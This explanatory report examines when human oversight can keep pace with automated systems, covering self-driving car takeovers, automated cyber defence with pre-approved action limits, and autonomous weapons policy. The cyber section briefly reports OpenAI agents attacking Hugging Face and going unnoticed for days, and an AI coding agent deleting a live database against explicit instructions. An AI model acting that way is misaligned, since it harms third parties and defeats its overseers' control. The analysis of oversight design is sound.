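The operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road. The car was 74 metres from Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact, and someone who noticed her then would have had about 2.6 seconds to start braking hard. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the actual operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight.

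The investigators called this a typical effect of automation complacency, which is closely related to the automation bias of the Patriot crews. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so an operator had little reason to expect trouble. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings.

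Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its braking system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Still, the car came with a system that could act in the time available, and Uber had turned it off and relied on a driver who could not react that quickly.

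After the crash, Uber restored Volvo's automatic braking, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove. It also removed the rule that kept the system from braking hard when doing so could only soften an impact.

### What Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN treaty register. The original version limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour, and the version in force since January 2023 allows 130. Drivers may use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

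When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. It must make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its own lane, or on the hard shoulder if it can change lanes safely.

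At 30 metres a second, the car covers 300 metres during those 10 seconds and another 112 while stopping. It must therefore signal the driver to take over at least 412 metres before any problem known in advance, such as the end of a suitable road. If it detects a problem later than that, it must signal at once and keep control until the driver responds. If a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary or steer away without waiting for the driver.

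The car also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep just after passing the checks could therefore be asleep for 55 seconds before the car began to stop. At 30 metres a second, the car would have to drive itself safely for 1.65 kilometres in that time.

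These rules deal with several weaknesses the experiments found. Built-in screens switch off when the transition demand begins, and holding the wheel does not end the demand unless the driver is also attentive or steers, brakes or accelerates. But the car cannot switch off a phone in the driver's hand, the distraction that lengthens takeovers most.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt systems from the regulation if regulators have already approved them under a broader UN regulation on automated driving.

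### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Google's self-driving project, which later became the taxi company Waymo, gave up on handovers after tests in 2013 in which employees dozed or used their phones on the freeway. Its taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. When a situation is ambiguous, for instance because cones seem to close a street, the car can send pictures and a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether the suggestion is safe and does the driving.

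In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that these assistants guide the cars and do not drive them. He also said that some of them work in the Philippines, which raised concerns about delay. Light in an optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 kilometres between San Francisco and Manila, so a round trip takes at least 110 milliseconds. A taxi moving at 15 metres a second travels less than 2 metres in that time. If the assistant then needs ten seconds to understand the pictures, the taxi travels another 150 metres. Moving the assistants closer would therefore not make them useful in an emergency.

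Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm this, and that the surge of requests caused delays. Some cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion.

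Suppose an assistant needs 30 seconds to handle each request. If every car needs help once an hour, one assistant can serve at most 120 cars. If every car needs help once every five minutes, the limit falls to ten. Waiting cars can block a street or a fire engine, so the company needs either more staff or cars that need help less often. But a stationary taxi can usually wait for an answer, unlike a car approaching a pedestrian.

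### When a person can be the fallback

A person can serve as the fallback if the car can drive safely for as long as a slow driver needs to take over, and can stop by itself if the driver never responds. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers in moderate traffic took an average of 3.32 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.44. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail of slow responses, one driver in a hundred would need more than 8 seconds and one in a thousand more than 11. If 100,000 cars each needed their driver to take over once a week, then even with every driver awake, about 100 drivers a week would take longer than 11 seconds.

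The table applies this to four events at 30 metres a second.

| Event | Time available | Who can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| The motorway exit is 5 kilometres ahead | 167 seconds | The driver, with time to settle in |
| Roadworks come into view at 500 metres | 17 seconds | Most drivers, if the car can stop when one does not respond |
| A stopped lorry comes into view at 150 metres | 5 seconds | The car, or a driver who is already watching |
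| A load falls onto the road 40 metres ahead | 1.3 seconds | The car, and perhaps only to reduce the impact |

Better sensors would detect some events sooner and so move them up the table, and Zhang and colleagues think improving sensors is a better use of engineers' effort than designing new kinds of alert. For the last two events, a level 2 car still depends partly on a driver who has been watching without a break, which people do badly. A carmaker cannot reasonably count on a person who has had nothing to do for an hour to react within a second or two, but it can check the driver's eyes and add emergency braking, as Uber did after Tempe.

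## Automated cyber defence

Many defensive steps on a network can be reversed. If software cuts off a computer by mistake, for example, a defender can reconnect it. Organisations can therefore let software take such steps immediately, within limits that a person has set beforehand, and correct errors later. Errors are harder to contain when a step affects millions of computers at once, or when nobody has tested how to undo it.

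### From break-in to spread

An intruder who gets into one computer on a network usually tries to reach others. CrowdStrike (2026), an American company that sells security software, calls the time this takes breakout time. In the criminal break-ins it observed in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. If an analyst needs 5 minutes to open an alert and 10 to investigate it, 14 minutes remain to stop the intruder in the average case. In the fastest case, the intruder reaches another computer before the analyst opens the alert.

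Some criminals break in and then pass their access to another group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and this transfer fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The figures come from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins and also sells defences. The first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in, which leaves little to do afterwards, so the fall does not mean that the criminals now decide faster.

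In Mandiant's investigations, the median time to discover an intrusion was 14 days. That is about 700 times the average breakout time that CrowdStrike reported, though the two companies studied different cases.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows a similar delay. AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked it from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them, according to its technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face may have noticed the attack before announcing it, so its delay could be shorter than the dates suggest. But although OpenAI had the power to stop the agents, it could not do so in response to the attack until it knew what they had done.

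### Which steps cannot wait

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) rules out having a person approve each action wherever there is less time to act than a competent person needs for the review. The table applies this test to six common steps.

| Step | Cost of waiting | How to undo it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic from one address | A flood of traffic or a theft of data continues | Let the block expire | Software |
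| Isolate a computer from the network | The intruder may reach other computers | Reconnect it | Software, if staff have tested reconnection |
| Revoke a password and end open sessions | The intruder keeps acting as the user | Issue a new password | Software, except for accounts that emergency work depends on |
| Install a correction on an important server | The flaw stays open | Return to the old version | A person, unless tests and an automatic return are in place |
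| Erase and rebuild a computer | Little, once it is isolated | Restore a backup, perhaps losing recent work | A person |
| Retrain the software that detects attacks | Usually little | Difficult, because errors may go unnoticed | A person |

Automated responses give people time to make slower decisions. Once software has isolated a computer, an intruder can no longer use it to reach other computers, and an analyst can spend an hour deciding whether to erase it.

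The number of suspicious events is a separate reason to automate. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the company's systems flag more than 14 million events a day for analysis, or about 162 a second. If people spent ten seconds on each, it would take about 4,900 of them, working eight-hour shifts, to get through a day's events. The company sends customers about 36,000 alerts a year, roughly one for every 142,000 flagged events.

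### Limits that a person approves in advance

Ghanem calls his design for advance control an action envelope. An accountable person defines a class of actions that the software may take and sets bounds on them, such as how many computers it may isolate and for how long. Each action must be reversible within a time that the organisation can tolerate. The software acts at full speed within these bounds, and people audit its actions afterwards. The software may not take any other action without approval, however urgent it is.

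Only people may change the envelope or retrain the detection software. Otherwise, an attacker who can influence the training data could teach the software to treat an intrusion as normal.

Ghanem expects people to catch more errors by auditing a sample of actions than by approving every one, because a constant stream of requests makes reviewers careless. This is plausible given what happened to Patriot crews, but he presents it as a hypothesis and reports no experiment.

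The organisation also has to test whether it can reverse an action. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The company limited the damage by restoring its data from a backup.

### A false alarm in a hospital

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a computer on a hospital ward starts sending thousands of files to an unfamiliar address. A technician has set up a new backup, but the defence software classifies the transfer as theft and isolates the computer. Nurses can no longer open patient records on it and have to use the one at the next desk.

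The hospital's head of security has set four limits:

- An isolation ends after 15 minutes unless a person extends it, much as a trading halt ends by itself.
- The software may isolate the same computer only twice a day.
- It may isolate no more than five computers at once, and never two on the same ward.
- It may not isolate computers that run patient monitors, ventilators or drug pumps.

The software alerts an engineer on call, who can reconnect the computer immediately. If the engineer sleeps through the alert, the computer reconnects after 15 minutes. The backup may then trigger a second isolation, bringing the ward's total time without the computer that day to at most 30 minutes.

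The limit on numbers matters more if the technician has set up the same backup on all 400 of the hospital's computers. Without limits, the software isolates all of them until staff arrive at 8 a.m., a loss of 2,400 computer-hours over six hours. If it can isolate no more than five at once, the loss is at most 30 computer-hours. The limit also stops an attacker from shutting down the hospital by setting off false alarms.

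These limits also weaken the defence against a real intruder. The system will not automatically isolate a sixth computer, and if the engineer has not responded after 15 minutes, the isolation of the first computer expires and the intruder regains access to it. The isolation should therefore last longer than the engineer is likely to need to respond. If a response sometimes takes 25 minutes, a limit of 30 would be safer than 15.

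How certain the software must be depends on the cost of isolation. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, L the loss that isolation would then prevent and C the cost of isolating the computer, isolation is worthwhile when:

p > C / L

If isolating a ward computer costs $1,000 in lost work and would prevent a loss of $100,000, the software should act on any alarm with more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. This policy would save money even if nearly all the isolations were mistakes. Isolating a computer that runs a ventilator could kill the patient, so staff who can see the patient should make that decision.

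### From disclosure of a flaw to its use

Defenders also race to fix software flaws before attackers use them. Estimates of how long they have differ partly because security companies start counting from different events. CrowdStrike counts from the publication of exploit code, a program that shows how to use a flaw, as do its newer figures, reported in Lagonsin's *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (2026). Rapid7 counts from the flaw's disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). VulnCheck counts from the flaw's entry in the standard public catalogue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

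The most dramatic figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* says Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created it. The site measures time up to the first public sign of an exploit, which may come before any attack. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces the site's results up to July 2026.

| Measured by | Sells defences? | Result | Reported in |
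|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, first half of 2026 | Yes | 88% of observed use came within 48 hours of exploit code | CrowdStrike |
| CrowdStrike, published November 2026 | Yes | 91% within 48 hours; fastest 35 minutes | Lagonsin |
| Rapid7, 43 serious flaws, third quarter of 2026 | Yes | Average of three days; 71% within a week | Help Net Security |
| VulnCheck, 884 flaws first seen in use in 2025 | Yes | 29% on or before the day of publication | Infosecurity Magazine |
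| Mandiant, 2025 | Yes | Average of seven days before a correction was available | Kutscher |
| Zero Day Clock, flaws published in 2026 | Its creator's employer does | Average of about three hours, against 2.3 years for 2018 | *Certifying Ghosts* |

All of these companies profit when customers fear fast attacks. Their figures may still be accurate, but most cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and attackers never use many of the others. Averages can also mislead. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 3,164 flaws with public exploit code. The median time until that code appeared was 2 days, but the mean was 91 because the code for a few flaws took much longer to appear.

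The Zero Day Clock's fall to three hours is probably exaggerated. If attackers use half of each year's flaws after one day and the other half after 400 days, the true average is about 200 days. But six months into a new year, the data for that year contain only the flaws used after one day, so the average appears to be one day. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) avoids this error by counting a flaw only if the data cover the whole period under study. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, adds that hardly anyone tracked exploited flaws in 2018, which makes comparisons with that year unreliable.

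VulnCheck's data suggest a smaller change. The share of flaws exploited by the day they were published rose from 23.6 per cent in 2024 to 29 per cent in 2025, but the timing of attacks otherwise stayed much the same.

Individual attacks can still come very quickly. The developers of React, a widely used tool for building websites, disclosed a serious flaw on 3 December 2025 and released a fix the same day. Two groups linked to China were attacking within 24 hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). When attackers use a flaw before it is disclosed, defenders have no fix to install and can only detect the intruder and limit the damage.

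### DARPA's contests between machines

DARPA has held two contests to test whether machines can find and fix software flaws without human help. In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, on 4 August 2016, seven systems defended programs they had never seen before and looked for weaknesses in their opponents' copies. They ran for more than eight hours with no human input and had to fix flaws within seconds. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million, according to DARPA (2016).

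*ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team behind a later winner, notes that the programs were simplified and ran on an artificial type of computer. Corrections could also do harm. Gizmodo reported that most systems found most of the flaws, but those that failed to keep their programs running hardly ever recovered. Mayhem then entered a tournament against human experts and finished last, as DARPA's programme manager had expected.

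The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge inserted flaws into real open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final. Seven systems built around language models together found 54 of the 63 inserted flaws and corrected 43 (68 per cent of the total, or 80 per cent of those found). They also found 18 real flaws already in the software and supplied corrections for 11. The average cost was about $152 a task. Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung, won the first prize of $4 million.

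The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a correction, which is far faster than the usual weeks or months but slower than the average breakout in CrowdStrike's data. Even a fully automatic correction would often arrive too late to stop an intruder who is already inside, so isolation would still have to come first.

### Whether a human check is a handicap

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that human review, in some settings, has become "the step that ensures we lose". It applies the hyperwar forecast to networks, predicting that an opponent who lets software decide will act sooner. It also warns that reviewers who cannot check the software's work only add delay.

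The argument for removing human review is convincing for isolating a computer or blocking an address, where a minute can matter and an error does little harm. It is weaker for correcting flaws. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a report by the rating agency Moody's, which found that organisations took a median of 87 days to correct flaws that attackers were already using. If human review took one of those days, removing it would save about 1 per cent of the time. The AI attacker that the argument assumes is also partly hypothetical. Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in only 8 per cent of the threat reports it tracked, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets.

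An automatic error can do widespread damage. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to the data its software uses to recognise attacks, and Windows computers that received it crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by its own account, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed, and on many of them somebody had to delete the faulty file by hand.

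Human approval would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike crashes. The company's automatic check passed the faulty file because the check contained an error, and a person glancing at the file would have had little chance of noticing the problem. Limiting the update's initial scope would have helped more. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1 per cent of the computers that crashed and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 per cent would have gone an hour without the new protection, which is a small risk unless a fast attack is already spreading. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases.

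The Cipher Brief article also recommends different rules for reversible and irreversible actions, a position close to Ghanem's. By that standard, software should not strike back at an attacking computer without a person's approval. That computer may belong to another victim, perhaps a hospital, and the defender cannot reconnect or repair a machine that someone else owns. American policy on autonomous weapons does not settle the question, because it excludes cyber tools.

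## American policy and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Because a missile strike cannot be undone, governments have tried to set rules for how much a weapon may do without a person. The American military has had a policy on this since 2012, and diplomats in Geneva have discussed international rules for more than a decade. Both face the difficulty that a rule requiring a human decision before every shot would forbid defences that have only seconds to work.

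### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers two kinds of weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though software may track them, time the shot and steer the weapon. A Ukrainian drone that steers itself into a truck its pilot has marked would be semi-autonomous.

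Designers must ensure that the people who command or operate either kind of weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Those circumstances include the time available. The judgment concerns the use of force in general, not each shot. A commander who sends a weapon to a stretch of sea for an hour, knowing that only enemy warships are there, has exercised judgment even if nobody approves the individual attacks.

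The directive's other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator takes and which the weapon performs. Engineers must test it against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review it. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a two-day search of a whole province can meet the first requirement as easily as a ten-minute search of a valley, if that is what the commander intends.

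### Senior approval, not a human in the loop

American policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Most autonomous weapons instead need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding.

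These officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. If they approve, the military may field a weapon that chooses its own targets, and the directive does not bar the officials from approving one that attacks people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

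The belief probably persists because officials often describe current practice, which is stricter than the rule. For example, the Pentagon has said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions." Just Security gives another example, Anduril's Altius drone. It can carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. Under the directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes normally needs senior approval even if its crews never use the autonomous one.

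According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. Three officials could approve such a deployment without changing the directive. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 predicts a future in which software starts actions and people monitor them. That future would therefore not require a new weapons policy.

### The exemption for attacks that are too fast

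American policy exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior approval when they defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to decide, and a saturation attack involves too many weapons for people to handle one by one. The Phalanx is the standard example of an exempt weapon.

The table compares the 2023 text with its predecessor, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

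| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What exempt defences may target | Anything except people | Materiel, meaning military equipment and supplies |
| What they may defend | Crewed platforms and bases | The same, plus uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Where the weapon may be | On the platform it defends | There, or elsewhere on a network |
| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same for crewed platforms and bases; no such condition for uncrewed craft |
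| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and area |

The change for uncrewed craft addresses a real problem, because a robotic boat far from shore may lose its radio link just as a missile approaches. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that could defend the boat automatically needed senior approval. But the original exemption existed because a late decision could kill the crew, and that reason doesn't apply to an uncrewed boat.

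Leaving out the condition about time makes the exemption even wider. Suppose a motorboat approaches a robotic vessel at 10 metres a second and the vessel detects it 2 kilometres away. A person has more than three minutes to look at the pictures and call the motorboat by radio. A weapon that fires without waiting for an answer could still avoid senior review if an operator supervises it and it selects the boat rather than the people in it. Neither version of the exemption clearly excludes a crewed boat or aircraft as a target.

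The exemption also depends on a definition that is hard to meet when time is shortest. Operators of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A supervisor can switch off a Phalanx after it fires at the wrong object, but the burst that hit USS Missouri in 1991 ended before anyone could have stopped it. A gun that defends a ship in the last mile may fail the definition if operators must be able to prevent the first mistake. It passes if they only need to be able to prevent further mistakes, but then supervision cannot protect the first aircraft it hits by mistake.

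The 2023 policy also dropped a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft be designed not to choose new targets after losing contact. The corresponding exemption from senior approval now covers only weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use. A drone that began choosing targets whenever its link failed would have such a mode, so it would need approval from three senior officials unless another exemption applied.

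### The review ordered in June 2026

A June 2026 presidential memorandum on speeding up the military's use of artificial intelligence required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed by the end of September. Any new text would replace the 2023 wording described here.

Just Security recommends clearer definitions rather than an overhaul. In its example of what is unclear, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. Under the directive, a particular formation counts as a target that a person has selected, but a type of tank does not. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the scouts saw it, an area of 314 square kilometres.

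If the drones then search the whole circle for tanks, they may find different ones, or a tank whose crew is surrendering. It is unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers them. Limiting the search to within 2 kilometres of the original position would cut the area to about 13 square kilometres. More tanks would escape, but the drones would be much more likely to attack the ones the commander meant.

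### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether that agreement would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the elements the following week at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, and details of how people are to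 exercise them. They also require that people be able to understand the weapons' likely effects in different circumstances.

States already disagree about what the requirement means. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the report's references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Under that interpretation, a Phalanx in automatic mode and a weapon that searches a large area for days could both comply.

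In den Bosch's summary does not mention limits on time or area. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had a paragraph on the duration, area and number of engagements, but it does not reliably show the agreed wording. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

The December 2025 draft would have confined autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The group had also dropped that restriction by July 2026, according to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC still considered the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

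### "Meaningful human control" as a legal standard

Campaigners have long wanted a treaty to require "meaningful human control". A person who only presses a button when told to would not meet that standard, so it addresses the main weakness of rules that only require a human to be present. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is weaker because a person can exercise judgment when planning an attack and then have no influence over it. The experts' wording combines control and judgment but leaves out "meaningful". During the experts' September session, critics organised an event about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

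Phrases such as "meaningful human control" give a court or an inspector little to measure. A supervisor with five seconds to veto an attack has some control, but lawyers could argue for years over whether it is meaningful. It is easier to establish afterwards how long a weapon was active, how large an area it searched and what it could attack. A treaty could use the general phrase to state its purpose and add limits on duration, area and targets that can be enforced.

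### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within a year.

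About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and delegates argued overnight about a few words. Some would not accept the verb "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

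The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with a compromise. The parties agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, "Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots," *Los Angeles Times*, 2026). According to Anews, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 it will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, objected that states had merely agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year. Both descriptions are accurate. The group now has a mandate to develop an instrument, which is more than it had before, but any country that opposes binding rules can still block them in 2028.

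Supporters could also leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere. The UN General Assembly does not require consensus, and in October 163 states in one of its committees backed a call for negotiations. Campaigners went outside the convention to ban landmines in the 1990s, and the United States, Russia and China have still not joined the resulting treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those countries would not bind their forces, though it might discourage other countries from buying the weapons.

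### New rules or existing law

Both sides accept that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The UN General Assembly has affirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with that law.

The United States and Russia argue that general rules are enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. In September Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. He also said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. General rules have the advantage of applying to weapons nobody has invented yet, and they do not ban a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier.

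The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target people directly. It wants restrictions on the rest, including limits on how long they operate and over what area. Many of the states that want a treaty hold similar views. Some also argue that humanitarian law leaves a gap in accountability, because it places duties on states and people, not on machines.

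The existing protocols are a good argument for specific rules. General humanitarian law already applied to mines and blinding lasers, but states still considered it useful to say exactly what was forbidden. The limits inside a weapon's software are harder to inspect than a laser, so a treaty would need records of how armies used their weapons, and armies are reluctant to share them.

### Three standards applied to missiles and people

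A rule could require a person to approve each strike, give a supervisor enough time to veto it, or set limits on the weapon before it starts. How well each approach works depends on the target and the time available.

Suppose a warship's radar detects six missiles at once, 20 kilometres away and approaching at 850 metres a second. They will hit in about 24 seconds. The ship's defences need 8 seconds to respond, and an officer needs 10 to understand the display and decide, which leaves about 5 to spare. If the radar first detects the missiles at 10 kilometres, the officer has only about 4 seconds to decide.

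Suppose a drone guarding a base detects three people 1,500 metres away, walking towards the base with long objects on their shoulders. At 1.5 metres a second, they will arrive in nearly 17 minutes.

| Standard | Missiles at 20 km | Missiles at 10 km | People at 1,500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | In time for one of the six | Too late for any | Ample time |
| A veto lasting 10 seconds | In time, if one veto covers all six | Too late | Too short to find out who they are |
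| Limits set in advance | Works | Works | Cannot establish who they are |

What counts as one strike affects whether the ship can defend itself with a human in the loop. If the officer may approve all six missiles together, as the American definition of a target group would probably allow, it can do so at 20 kilometres. At 10 kilometres, a treaty that required either individual approval or a usable veto would leave the ship undefended.

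Limits set in advance let the ship respond at both distances. For the next 30 minutes, the captain could allow automatic fire at objects that approach at an altitude below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than three minutes to cover 10 kilometres, so the crew could decide separately whether to fire at it. The limits would not protect a friendly fighter returning low and fast, so the captain would also have to keep friendly aircraft out of the area.

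The three people may be soldiers carrying rifles or farmers carrying tools. A guard has 17 minutes to watch them, call out a warning or send a patrol. A longer veto period would give the guard time to check, but the drone would still attack if the guard looked away. If the drone needed the guard's approval to attack, farmers would be safe even when the guard wasn't paying attention, and the guards would lose little because the people are still far off.

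Limits on the time and area in which an autonomous weapon operates help least when the target is a person, because they do not show whether that person is a lawful target. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands to surrender becomes protected within a second. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. It sees much less risk with objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, because they are unlikely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes.

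If gunmen opened fire on a base from 100 metres away, an automatic gun might respond sooner than the guards and save some of them. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rule out such a gun. But the guards could still shoot back, and a weapon that attacks anyone holding something like a rifle would also threaten the soldiers defending the base. The ban would not stop machines from killing people, since they could still attack tanks and warships with crews inside.

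The American directive and the Red Cross proposal both allow a supervised gun that shoots down missiles, so they are closer on missile defence than they appear from the argument in Geneva. They differ most over weapons that select people as targets. The Red Cross would ban these, while the directive lets three officials decide whether to approve them.
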